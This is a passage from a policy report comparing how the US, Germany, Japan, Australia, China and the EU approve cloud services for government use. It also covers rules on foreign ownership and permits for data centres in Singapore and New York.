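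The 104 services must have come through the older process, because FedRAMP did not expect to list its first 20x approvals until July 2025. Automated evidence therefore cannot explain how quickly they were approved. Nextgov dates the fall in waiting times to the launch of 20x, and the reform may still have changed how FedRAMP's staff worked. The waiting times are counted from when FedRAMP receives the application, so they leave out the months that a company spends preparing and, on the older route, looking for a sponsor.

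FedRAMP's July 2026 inbox test covered about 660 certified services. C1Secure put the number at about 500 that month, but FedRAMP's own test is better evidence. By that count, the number of certified services had nearly doubled in less than two years. No more than 26 of them had come through 20x, because MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* gives 26 as the total number of pilot certifications. About 100 more companies have since entered the 20x process.

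Nobody has good figures on what an authorisation costs. In 2024 GAO found estimates ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Agencies and providers had calculated them in different ways, partly because OMB had never told them which costs to track. GAO warned that without consistent data, OMB would find it hard to tell whether it had reduced costs. C1Secure, which sells a product that is supposed to be cheaper, says the older route cost providers between $250,000 and $1 million and took 12 to 15 months. FedRAMP consulted on reporting assessment costs in January 2026. A company on the 20x route does not have to find a sponsor but has to build and maintain its automated checks, so it is hard to say in advance which route would cost it less.

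### AI services

In August 2025, FedRAMP published criteria for giving some AI services priority, and on 2 September it added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its list of prioritised services. It then reserved places for such services in its second 20x pilot, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026. According to FedRAMP (2026), the only other eligible applicants were companies that had passed the first pilot and suppliers of tools FedRAMP considered critical, such as software for sharing security evidence.

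AI companies have been among the first to benefit. By November 2026, ChatGPT had a pilot Class C certification, Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot Class B certification, and products from Anthropic had entered the process. Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, received the first Class C certification under the full rules. MeriTalk reports that agencies can buy one of Perplexity's products for 25 cents per agency until the end of March 2027.

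These certifications concern the service around the AI model. The indicators cover things such as accounts, network traffic, logs, backups and software changes. They also apply to the machines that hold the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. A certificate is therefore some evidence that the provider protects the model from outsiders.

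FedRAMP certification is not evidence that a model gives correct answers. Perplexity promised the government accurate AI when it announced its certification, but FedRAMP's indicators do not test accuracy. They also do not set limits on a model's capabilities or test how it behaves when a web page it reads contains hidden instructions. An agency that wants to use a chatbot to help decide benefit claims would have to test it on such claims itself.

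### The dispute over the reform

Former FedRAMP staff told ProPublica that the programme has become little more than a rubber stamp for industry. It has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, and is approving services at a record rate. GSA replied that FedRAMP has stronger oversight than when GCC High arrived in 2020. It said FedRAMP's job is to decide whether a provider has supplied enough information for agencies to use.

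The review of GCC High shows why the former staff are worried. Reviewers spent 480 hours on it, which equals 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. At that pace, two dozen people who did nothing else could review about 100 services a year, roughly the number that FedRAMP approved in under nine months of fiscal 2025. GCC High was unusually complicated, and most services should need far less time. But FedRAMP wants to list thousands, and its staff could not examine each one nearly as closely.

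FedRAMP is responding by having software do more of the checking. The GCC High review lends this approach some support, since after three years of argument about diagrams the reviewers still did not know how the service protected its data. FedRAMP also says that under 20x, a provider's evidence always reflects the current state of its service, which an annual report cannot do.

However, the evidence can be current only for what the provider measures. Suppose the claims company also uses contractors, who are not on the personnel department's list, and its first program skips their accounts. A contractor who left in March could still log in to the claims database in September. The first program would report no failures because it does not check that account, and the second would also miss it because it tests only accounts the company has already disabled. Running the checks more often would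 not help, but a person who asked what happens when a contractor leaves might find the problem in minutes.

This makes the independent assessor more important under 20x, who must judge whether the provider chose the right checks as well as whether it passed them. The provider still chooses and pays the assessor, as it did on the older route, so the reform does not remove the commercial pressure that critics saw in the GCC High case. GSA told ProPublica that this arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet their ethical and contractual obligations.

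Agencies are supposed to provide another check, since they can read a provider's evidence and refuse to use its service, but many are not ready to do this. FedTech reported in May 2026 that most agencies had not reviewed a 20x package and that many did not know what to do with one. In June, GAO made 12 recommendations to the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration because they had not fully implemented key cloud security practices. GAO had earlier found nine agencies using services without FedRAMP authorisation.

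FedRAMP requires more assurance for Classes B and C under its final rules than it did in the pilots. It says agencies already use the pilot services widely, but acknowledges that it lacks the data to show this. Only one Class C service had been certified under the full rules by early November 2026, so nobody can yet compare the two routes by how often attackers break into the services approved through each.

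## How do approval schemes in other countries differ?

Germany, Japan, Australia and China all have schemes for checking the cloud services that public bodies use, but the schemes differ in who does the checking and who makes the final decision. A provider may receive a place on a government list, a certificate, or only a long report that each customer has to read. Many providers already have one or both of the private credentials ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, which overlap with the German and Japanese schemes.

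### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages risks to its information. The organisation decides which part of its business to include, identifies the risks there, and chooses controls to address them. An annex to the standard lists 93 controls, and the organisation can leave out any it justifies not needing. A certifying body audits this management system, issues a certificate that usually lasts three years, and returns each year for a shorter audit. *Understanding C5*, published by the software company Thinkproject, points out that the standard does not explain in detail how to implement its requirements. Two certified companies may therefore protect their accounts in quite different ways.

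A certificate's scope matters as much as the standard. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issues certificates for a national version of ISO 27001. BSI (2026) certified the hosting company plusserver for data centre operation and network connections for its cloud, hosting and colocation (renting space for one's own machines) services. A customer would need other evidence about the cloud software running in those data centres.

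SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a provider's controls. The criteria come from the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, so a SOC 2 report on a data centre may not cover availability. The Type II reports that FedRAMP accepts for Class A cover a period, often six or 12 months, whereas a Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a single date.

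If an auditor found that the claims company had left a former contractor's account open for six months, ISO/IEC 27001 would require the company to correct the fault and its cause. The company could then keep its certificate, which would not mention the fault. A SOC 2 Type II report would list the fault as an exception next to the test that found it, so a buyer who read the whole report would see it even if the auditor's overall opinion was favourable. Neither the certificate nor the report would show that the company's systems were safe from attackers.

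### Four countries compared

Australia and China each have two schemes that matter here.

| Scheme | What the provider receives | Criteria | Who checks | How long it lasts | Who must use it | Number approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5, Germany | An auditor's report | BSI's catalogue, with 168 criteria in the 2026 edition | An auditor the provider chooses | Buyers should review a report every year | Cloud services that process patient data in the statutory health system | More than a dozen reports, by an old BSI count |
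| ISMAP, Japan | A place on a government list | ISMAP's control standard | An audit firm that ISMAP has approved | Renewal requires a new audit | Ministries, in general | 77 services in June 2025 |
| IRAP, Australia | An assessor's report | The government's Information Security Manual | An assessor endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate | 24 months for cloud services | Federal bodies that outsource computing, up to Secret | No public list |
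| Hosting Certification Framework, Australia | A certificate from the Department of Home Affairs | Ownership, control, supply chain and physical security | The department or a team it authorises | Reviewed every year | Federal bodies, for sensitive data and systems rated PROTECTED | 21 whole data centres, 38 enclosed areas and 16 cloud services in May 2026 |
| Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), China | A test result for a system graded from 1 to 5 | National standards | A licensed testing firm | One year from Level 3 upwards | Almost anyone who runs a network in China | Grades systems; no list of approved services |
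| Government cloud assessment, China | Government approval of a cloud platform | National standards and a review of the provider | A technical body, then a government panel | Three years | Intended for government bodies and critical infrastructure | No firm figure |

The figures measure different things. The Department of Home Affairs' *Certified Service Providers* lists Amazon's entire Australian cloud as a single entry. In Japan, the internet provider IIJ (2026) announced separate registrations for its login service and its web security gateway. The Japanese figure, from Hamamoto's *ISMAP Explained*, has probably changed, because the Digital Agency's *Updated ISMAP cloud service list, etc* (2026) records an update on 31 August. The German figure is much older. Its source, BSI's *Criteria catalogue C5*, still presents the 2019 revision as the latest.

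### One decision or many

Japan comes closest to approving a cloud service once for the whole government. Microsoft, whose cloud is registered, says Japanese agencies can buy registered services without carrying out their own assessments. Washinmura (2026) reports that ministries generally have to buy from the list of registered services and that local governments increasingly buy from it too. However, a ministry that relies on the list alone may never check whether its own settings are safe. FedRAMP leaves that check to each US agency.

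Germany leaves the decision to the customer. BSI writes the criteria for C5, the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, and private auditors examine providers against them. BSI's *C5 introduction* states that BSI does not help choose the auditor or check the reports. Customers should obtain the report, compare it with their own risks and decide whether the basic level of security is enough. This costs the state little, but BSI has no routine way to notice a lenient auditor.

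Australia has tried both approaches. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and intelligence agency, used to maintain a central list of certified clouds. According to its *Cloud Assessment and Authorisation FAQ* (2020), the list closed on 27 July 2020 and every certification on it became void. Federal bodies must now judge the services themselves, using reports from assessors in the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). ASD has more control over these assessors than BSI has over C5 auditors. It sets their entry exam, and they may not accept contract terms that would stop it from reviewing their evidence.

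Eight months after closing the list, Australia began certifying providers centrally again, for a different purpose. The Department of Home Affairs' *Framework overview* dates the Hosting Certification Framework to March 2021. The framework focuses on who owns, controls and supplies a provider. This division of labour is sensible because an agency knows how sensitive its own data is but is badly placed to find out who owns the land under a data centre or the company that cleans it.

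China combines the two approaches. Under MLPS, which the Ministry of Public Security oversees, operators grade each system by the harm that damage to it could cause. A cloud platform and a customer's system running on it have separate grades and tests. Under measures that took effect in September 2019, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government departments also assess whole cloud platforms intended for government use. They consider the provider's finances, the background of staff who can access customers' data, the supply chain, and how easily customers could move their data elsewhere. Digital Policy Alert reports that a revised national standard for assessing cloud providers' security came into force on 1 February 2026.

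Local tenders give some idea of how Chinese public bodies use the results. The Beijing Cyberspace Administration, the city's internet regulator, sought more cloud capacity in *中共北京市委网络安全和信息化委员会办公室2026年政务云项目经费采购项目采购需求* because it had used up what it had. It noted that both of its existing clouds had passed an MLPS test and a separate cryptography assessment. It also planned to move its older systems off equipment not classed as "secure and controllable", a label that in practice favours Chinese products.

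### A verdict or a report

Australia's IRAP assessment has no pass mark. The Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP Consumer Guide* (2025) explains that the assessor identifies which controls in the Information Security Manual apply to the system, tests them, and gives each a result such as "effective", "ineffective" or "alternate control", which means that the organisation achieves the control's aim in another way. The assessor may recommend fixes but may not recommend for or against using the system. A senior official of the agency makes that decision.

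An assessor can also mark a control "no visibility" if they could not see it well enough to judge. This result would have suited the encryption in Microsoft's GCC High, which FedRAMP's reviewers still could not follow after three years. An Australian agency in the same position could read exactly which controls remained unclear, and might still accept the risk.

Providers would rather advertise that a service has passed, but ASD lets them state only that they have completed an assessment against the controls for a given level. It forbids them to call a service certified, approved or compliant. Providers do not always follow this rule, and a government spokesperson told IDM's *Understanding the Information Security Registered Assessors Program (IRAP)* that statements about IRAP certification are inaccurate. ASD lists the assessors but not the clouds they have assessed, so buyers cannot look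 up a provider. ASD tells providers to give potential customers the full report, because a cover letter alone does not contain enough information to judge the risks.

A buyer may also need several reports. If an Australian agency bought the claims company's software, one assessment would cover the rented machines, a second the software, and a third what the agency itself configures and manages. Each assessor builds on the reports for the layers beneath, so a control can be missed if two parties each assume the other is responsible for it.

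C5 also produces a report, which the auditor can prepare through either an attestation engagement or a direct engagement. FRC's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020), the British version of the international rules for such work, defines an attestation engagement as one in which someone other than the auditor first measures the subject against the criteria, and a direct engagement as one in which the auditor measures it. Like SOC 2, C5 has a Type 1 report for a single date and a Type 2 report for a period.

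The 2026 edition of C5 requires more detail. KPMG, which advises companies on C5, counts 168 criteria, up from 121, and reports that encryption key management grew from two controls to 14. Providers must meet the basic criteria and can add others for customers with greater needs. The auditor must now describe how the provider met each requirement, how it dealt with deviations, and what part subcontractors such as data centres play. According to KPMG, the new edition applies to assessment periods from 1 June 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026) applies it to audits that begin on or after that date. An audit that starts in July 2027 and covers the first half of that year would fall under the new edition only on the second reading.

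A list is easier to use than either kind of report, but also easier to misread. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells AI services, warns that customers take "registered" under ISMAP to mean that their data stays in Japan. ISMAP requires a provider to tell customers where it is based and which countries may hold their data, but not to keep the data in Japan. Microsoft's registration covers two Azure regions in Japan and 40 elsewhere.

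### When a report becomes compulsory

C5 began in 2016 as a voluntary guide, and BSI still publishes it as one, but the German parliament has made it compulsory for health care. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, explains that section 393 of the social code, in force since July 2024, covers cloud services in the statutory health system, which serves about 90% of the population. Providers have needed a Type 2 report since 1 July 2025, according to Rödl & Partner (2025), an audit and law firm. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* adds that whether a provider can supply banks, government agencies and services for digital passport photos often depends on C5.

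Germany's Federal Ministry of Health evidently regards an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as only a reasonable first step towards C5. Under its *Verordnung über gleichwertige Sicherheitsnachweise zum C5-Standard für Cloud-Computing-Dienste im Gesundheitswesen* (2025), a provider can offer the certificate as equivalent evidence for a limited time. According to the Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, the provider must document where it falls short of C5 and plan to close those gaps within 12 months. It then needs a Type 1 report within 18 months and a Type 2 report within 24.

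Compulsory national schemes are expensive for companies that sell in several countries. BSA, which represents software companies, cites one cloud provider's internal analysis, in which more than half of the audited controls in Japan's ISMAP matched SOC 2 and the ISO 27000 series. BSA concludes that companies pay for many duplicate audits without improving security. However, the analysis comes from a company that wants cheaper audits, and it does not show how important the unmatched controls are. BSA argues more convincingly that an audit costs about as much for a cheap software service as for a large infrastructure provider, so some providers keep such products off the ISMAP list. Japan has a lighter track, ISMAP-LIU, for software that agencies use for low-risk work. heise online similarly complains that C5 is affordable mainly for established companies.

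### Services, buildings and owners

Of these schemes, only Australia's Hosting Certification Framework certifies data centres in their own right. A provider can seek certification for a whole building or for an enclave, an area within it separated by a clear perimeter. The Department of Home Affairs' *Service Providers* requires certified cloud services to use only facilities that are certified or have been fully assessed as meeting the same requirements. Of the 59 certified facilities, 38 are enclaves, whose buildings may also house private customers. A perimeter keeps outsiders away from the government's machines, but a fire elsewhere in the building could still cut the machines' power or cooling. The framework therefore also covers how water, fuel and air conditioning would hold up in a disaster.

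Until 2023, South Korea's cloud security certification, CSAP, required providers to run public-sector work on equipment physically separate from the equipment used for other customers. It then allowed separation by software alone for the least sensitive systems, which made it much easier for global providers to qualify.

The Australian department also requires staff with access to secure areas to have security clearances, and the companies that supply guards, cleaners and technical maintenance to have low-risk owners. Checking the owners would not have revealed that the maintenance firms in Daejeon were unlicensed.

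The Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification steps* describes an assessment that takes three to six months on average. The provider then signs a deed, makes a declaration every year and lists its government contracts twice a year. It must report changes that could harm the government's interests, including new owners, new subcontractors and sales of land. The higher of the two certificates, Strategic, lets the government set conditions on ownership and control. The lower one, Assured, relies on smaller financial penalties if the provider breaches its certification. Every entry on the May 2026 list was Strategic.

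The framework has been hard for newcomers to enter. The department stopped registering new applicants on 3 November 2025 until it completes a reform, although companies already registered can still bid for contracts. The Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification Framework Invitation to Consultation* (2025) proposed regular audits and a graduated scale of sanctions. Gliddon's *Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms* (2026) reports that the department consulted on a new deed in April 2026, but only with providers already certified.

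Foreign ownership does not disqualify a provider in Australia. The department requires "low-risk entities" to own most of the company, and Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle all have Strategic certificates. Germany's C5 only requires providers and their parent companies to disclose which countries' laws they are subject to and where customers' data is. BSI published its criteria for independence from foreign providers in a separate, non-binding document on 27 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Federal Office for Information Security published Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A)*, 2026).

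## When does foreign ownership disqualify a cloud provider in Europe?

No EU-wide law yet excludes a cloud provider because of who owns it. France reserves its strictest national qualification for providers under European control, and in June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed similar limits for sensitive public contracts in all member states. Officials call these requirements sovereignty criteria, and they cover who owns and controls a service, where its data is stored and which countries' laws apply to it. Ordinary security audits barely address the risk that a foreign court or government could order a provider's owner to hand over a customer's data or stop serving that customer. This can happen even if the provider encrypts its data, vets its staff and passes every test.

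### Orders from abroad

The US law that Europeans cite most often is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018 while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland. Under the act, a provider within US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. The authorities still need a warrant or another legal order, which the provider can challenge in court. The act gives the authorities no new power to make a provider decrypt data.

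Moving servers to Europe does not protect data from US authorities if the provider's US parent can still retrieve it. According to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*, Cologne University reached the same conclusion in an opinion for the German interior ministry. A European headquarters does not fully protect the data either, because a US court may have jurisdiction over a foreign provider that does enough business in the United States. In June 2025, Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He added that no such transfer had ever happened.

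Repealing the CLOUD Act would not remove the risk of a government cutting off a service, because governments do that under other laws, mainly those on sanctions. In 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denies that it stopped serving the court. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that European policymakers cite the episode as proof of how quickly a service under US jurisdiction can disappear. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq makes a similar point about the abrupt suspension of a leading US AI model in June 2026.

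### SecNumCloud and the European certificate

SecNumCloud, a qualification from the French cyber security agency ANSSI, has combined technical requirements with limits on ownership since version 3.2, published in March 2022. The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or votes, and together they may hold no more than 39%. Foreign shareholders may not have a veto or appoint most of the board. If the provider depends on a foreign supplier, that supplier must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, and the provider must be able to keep the service running by itself.

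American technology can still qualify under French ownership. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software and obtained SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. A French law of May 2024 requires state bodies to protect particularly sensitive data in commercial clouds from access by non-EU governments, which steers them towards SecNumCloud-qualified services.

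France wanted the EU's own certificate to contain similar rules. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a first draft of the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS) in December 2020. Later drafts would have reserved the highest level for providers with European headquarters and no foreign control. The Netherlands was among the governments that objected, and a draft of March 2024 replaced the ownership rules with a requirement that providers disclose where they kept data and which laws applied to it. Eighteen European companies, including Airbus and Orange, protested, and the scheme stalled.

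The European Commission has since moved the question of ownership out of this dispute and into a separate law. It argues in the explanatory text of its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) that certification under the EU's Cybersecurity Act suits technical criteria but not sovereignty. EUCS, which the EU has still not adopted, would cover the technical criteria. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that includes measures against risky suppliers of hardware and software, and it expects work on EUCS to resume alongside the revision. The revision was still a proposal when the Commission published the cloud act in June.

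### Four levels of sovereignty

The Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services for the public sector into four "Union assurance levels". The table summarises the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The last row gives the Commission's expectations as reported by Digital Magazin.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
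| Control from outside the EU | Allowed | Allowed if the provider can prevent foreign access and disruption | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | Barred |
| Staff | No rule | In the EU; EU citizens if the buyer asks | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Technical support | May come from abroad, with safeguards | Only from within the EU | Only from EU residents and firms free of foreign control | As level 3 |
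| Cyber security | Current standards | European certificate, at least "substantial" | As level 2 | European certificate, "high" |
| Foreign software | No general rule | Allowed with code audits, blocks on remote interference and a plan for replacing it | As level 2 | Nobody outside the EU may control its development |
| First check | The provider itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |
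| Expected share of government data | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |

At every level, the provider must be established in the EU and keep its equipment and its customers' data there, with some exceptions if the buyer asks for them. From level 2 up, data generated by using the service may not be used to train an AI system operated from outside the EU. The requirements also cover AI systems that customers use remotely, which fall under the act's definition of cloud computing, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

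Level 1, the lowest level, has one criterion on foreign control. A provider with a foreign parent must guarantee that the parent's country does not require companies to report software flaws to its authorities before attackers are known to have used them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so companies under Chinese control would probably fail level 1.

The act defines control as the ability to exercise a decisive influence over a company, a definition taken from an EU defence law, and sets no fixed ownership limits like France's 24% and 39%. Auditors would look at everyone who holds at least 5% of the capital or votes, as well as vetoes, rights to nominate directors, large loans and very long supply contracts. A provider with an American investor who holds 30% of the shares and no special rights might therefore be acceptable at level 3, while SecNumCloud would exclude it automatically.

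Hardware is outside the criteria altogether. A level 4 cloud could run entirely on American chips.

### Who sets the level and who checks it

Each member state would have a year from the act's entry into force to assess which public activities matter for "public order", and would repeat the assessment every two years. It covers fields such as health, energy, policing and defence. For each activity, the government weighs how sensitive the data is and what would follow if a foreign state obtained it or interrupted the service. The government then assigns level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission sets the method and can overrule a level it considers inappropriate. If an activity needs a different service, the public body has at most 12 months to switch.

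Public bodies whose activities do not affect public order, such as tourist offices, must use a service recognised at level 1. Other public bodies may buy only services recognised at level 2, 3 or 4. A buyer can depart from these rules in exceptional cases if no recognised service meets its needs, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would be disproportionately expensive. Eubelius, a Belgian law firm, points out that the act does not define a disproportionate cost, whereas another recent Commission proposal presumes that a cost difference above 25% is disproportionate. The firm expects competitors to challenge buyers who use this exception.

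For levels 2 to 4, the provider chooses and pays an auditor, as under FedRAMP and Germany's C5. The auditor must not charge a fee that depends on the result or have sold the provider related services in the previous 12 months. The provider then submits a favourable report to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. That authority has 60 days to assess the evidence, and the other member states have another 60 to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission decides.

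At level 1, the provider assesses itself and the national authority examines the evidence. A small or medium-sized company's own declaration is valid throughout the EU without any prior check.

Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, warns that governments could assign different levels to the same activity, and that public bodies may put off moving to the cloud until they know which level they need.

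### A US-owned service in Frankfurt

Suppose an American company owns a German subsidiary that runs a cloud service in Frankfurt. A city's tax office stores its records there. The office encrypts each file before uploading it and keeps the keys on its own premises, so the provider holds only scrambled text.

The service should pass **Level 1** because the subsidiary is German and the equipment and data are in Frankfurt. American control does not matter at this level. Engineers in Seattle could provide support if the subsidiary kept track of what they did. The encryption is useful, but the criteria do not require it.

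At Level 2, the office's keys help but are not enough. If a US court ordered the parent to produce the tax records, the parent could at most supply files that were unreadable without the keys. But the annex calls for evidence that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for customer data, expressly including encrypted data. Customer data also covers records of who used the service and when, which the office's keys would not normally protect.

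Encryption also protects less if the office wants to do more than store its records. The machines in Frankfurt usually need readable data to search the records or run an AI model that summarises them. Some processors can shield data while they work on it, but the office then has to trust the processor's maker, which is probably also American.

The keys would not help if the parent stopped the service. To pass, the subsidiary would need its own copy of the software, European staff with sole control of the administrator accounts, and a way to keep running if updates from America ended. It would also have to refuse to apply American sanctions that EU or national law did not recognise. Its legal independence would be hardest to prove, because an owner can normally replace a subsidiary's directors. *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, a law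 firm's analysis on Mondaq, suggests that American companies with separate European staff and management may reach level 2, or possibly level 3.

At level 3, the service fails because its owner is American, however good the encryption is. The only way round this is for the Commission to approve the United States as a whole. That would require a suitable EU decision that the country protects personal data adequately. The country must also have no laws that could force a provider to hand over data in breach of EU rules, interrupt a service or apply foreign sanctions. WSGR Data Advisor considers it unclear whether the existing EU-US data protection arrangement, which covers only companies that sign up to it, would meet the first condition. American sanctions law and the CLOUD Act seem to put the other conditions out of reach for now. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said when she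 presented the act that the CLOUD Act makes level 3 difficult for American companies. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* quotes her as adding that most public services would need only levels 1 and 2.

The American company could sell the business to a German one and license the software to it. The service might then reach level 3 with the same machines and code, if its staff were EU citizens and the licence did not give the American company similar control.

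At **Level 4**, the service fails the ownership requirement, and the Commission cannot make an exception. Selling the service to a German company would not be enough, because an American company would still control the software's development.

### The dispute over ownership

The Commission argues mainly that promises and technical measures cannot remove a foreign government's power over an owner. Its proposal dismisses the "sovereign" versions that large providers now sell in Europe, on the grounds that they remain subject to foreign law and someone abroad could disrupt them. This seems too sweeping, since the Commission's level 2 accepts foreign-owned services that have adequate safeguards. But those safeguards are hard to check, as FedRAMP's review of Microsoft's GCC High showed. Auditors can usually trace a company's shareholders much more easily, although the act's wider test of control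 would take longer to apply than checking a share register.

The risk of being cut off depends more on how many services would stop at once than on encryption. The Commission says that three non-European companies control over 70% of Europe's cloud market, and that European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. An American provider would have strong commercial reasons not to abandon a European government, but it could not simply ignore an order from its own government. Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch MEP who is helping to steer the act through Parliament, warns that Europe's critical systems run on technology that someone else can switch off.

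Industry groups object to the cost. *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, from the British trade association techUK, puts the cost to the UK economy at £19.55 billion to £22.34 billion over five years. The estimate assumes that British firms lose access to public contracts at levels 3 and 4, and that a tenth of the effect spills over into private business. Britain already has an EU data protection decision, so it has a better chance than the United States of gaining approval for level 3, which would remove much of the loss. The figure measures lost sales by British firms, not how much more a European hospital or tax office would pay, which matters more for deciding whether the rule is worthwhile.

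Buyers would have less choice. techUK argues that Europe cannot supply the services the act would require public bodies to use, and Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* suggests that institutions could end up with certified providers that cannot support serious AI work. The Commission can reply that it expects only a tenth of government data to need levels 3 and 4, and that buyers may depart from the rules if no suitable service exists. These points answer the general objection about supply better than the one about AI. A police force that needed level 3 might find several European providers for its email but none with an AI model as good as the leading American ones. To use an American model, it would have to argue that nothing else was comparable.

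Some critics see the criteria as protectionism. Raconteur reports that the research group ICLE prefers a broader definition of a sovereign cloud, one that has criteria for performance and resilience and could include joint ventures with American firms. The law firm Hogan Lovells instead reads the act as a risk-based approach to procurement that does not exclude providers simply because they are foreign. The Commission relies on an exception in world trade rules that lets governments restrict procurement to protect public order.

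Parts of the act are hard to explain as protection against foreign orders. To be approved for level 3, a country must open its market to European cloud services and give them equivalent access to public contracts, however strong its legal safeguards are. In tenders for innovative cloud and AI services, buyers must also give credit for contributions to European industry, with a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120. The act openly aims to strengthen European suppliers as well as protect data, so the critics are at least partly right, but the legal risk is still real.

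Ownership also adds little to technical security. Customers of OVHcloud, a French company, lost their data in a fire in Strasbourg. European ownership does not help a provider patch software or prevent password theft. Defenders of the act can answer that it separately requires a security certificate from level 2 upwards, but the European certificate does not exist yet. Until it does, providers may use national schemes or, where there are none, show that they meet the highest standards in EU law. Two services at the same level may therefore have passed different tests.

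*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run and adapt a system. The act's treatment of hardware shows the difference. A level 4 provider would have no American parent that the United States could order to switch off the service, but the United States could still refuse to license replacement chips.

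### The act in Parliament

The act can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. In November 2026, Van Lanschot and his Spanish colleague Diego Solier presented a draft report with Parliament's first proposed changes. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), they fear that the Commission's version would allow "label shopping", in which a provider seeks recognition wherever the checks are easiest, and they want common standards and accredited auditors. Eurosmart (2026), a European industry association that supports the act, has also proposed amendments to protect the integrity of the levels.

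The draft report would replace much of the member states' discretion with a fixed list. techUK says that tax records, social security records and critical health information would need level 3, and that classified information and defence would need level 4. Governments could depart from the list only by notifying the Commission and documenting their reasons. Private companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking would have to assess their cloud services in this way, whereas the Commission would only allow them to. Organisations would have six months instead of 12 to leave a service that did not comply. The Council's draft, by contrast, removes defence and national security from the act.

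Under this list the Frankfurt tax office would need level 3 and would have to leave its American-owned provider, even though only the office held the keys. Matheson gives mid-March 2027 as the provisional date for the committee vote and April for the vote of the full Parliament. Final adoption is expected in late 2027, according to the Mondaq analysis. The Commission's text would apply a year after entering into force, so on that timetable the ownership rules would not bind public buyers until about the end of 2028.

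## When does a data centre need the state's permission to be built or run?

Data centres need the usual planning permission and grid connection, and a growing number of governments also have rules specifically for them. Singapore and New York ration new sites, while the EU and the US federal government want to speed up projects they favour. Singapore and the EU also supervise sites that are already running, and Malaysia plans to do more of this. These rules mostly concern electricity, land and outages. Governments that ask what the computers will be used for usually do so because they want more AI.

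### Rationing new sites

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were straining its supply of energy and land. It lifted the moratorium in 2022, but companies now have to compete for a fixed amount of capacity. Koh (2026), in *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*, reports that the first competition awarded 80 megawatts in 2023 to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. The second, in August 2026, awarded 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia. More than 20 companies or groups had submitted proposals.

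The Economic Development Board (EDB) runs the competition with IMDA, Singapore's telecoms and media regulator. EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) lists some criteria that are easy to check. The site must achieve a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 or better at full load and obtain the top level of Green Mark, a Singaporean environmental certificate. At least half of its power must come from approved green sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels built into walls. Other criteria are matters of judgement. Applicants must show how they would strengthen Singapore as a hub for technologies such as AI, how much they would invest, and what research or training they would support.

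EDB assesses all this "holistically", so a proposal can meet every technical requirement and still lose. A company that thinks its case is exceptional can also approach EDB through a separate scheme. This gives officials far more discretion than a certifying body has, and a losing bidder would struggle to prove that the officials had chosen wrongly. The winners' allocations are still provisional. According to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026), all four will build on Jurong Island, an industrial area where a state agency is developing a low-carbon data centre park.

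On 14 July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused the processing of applications for discretionary state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until a state agency has studied the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and local communities, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

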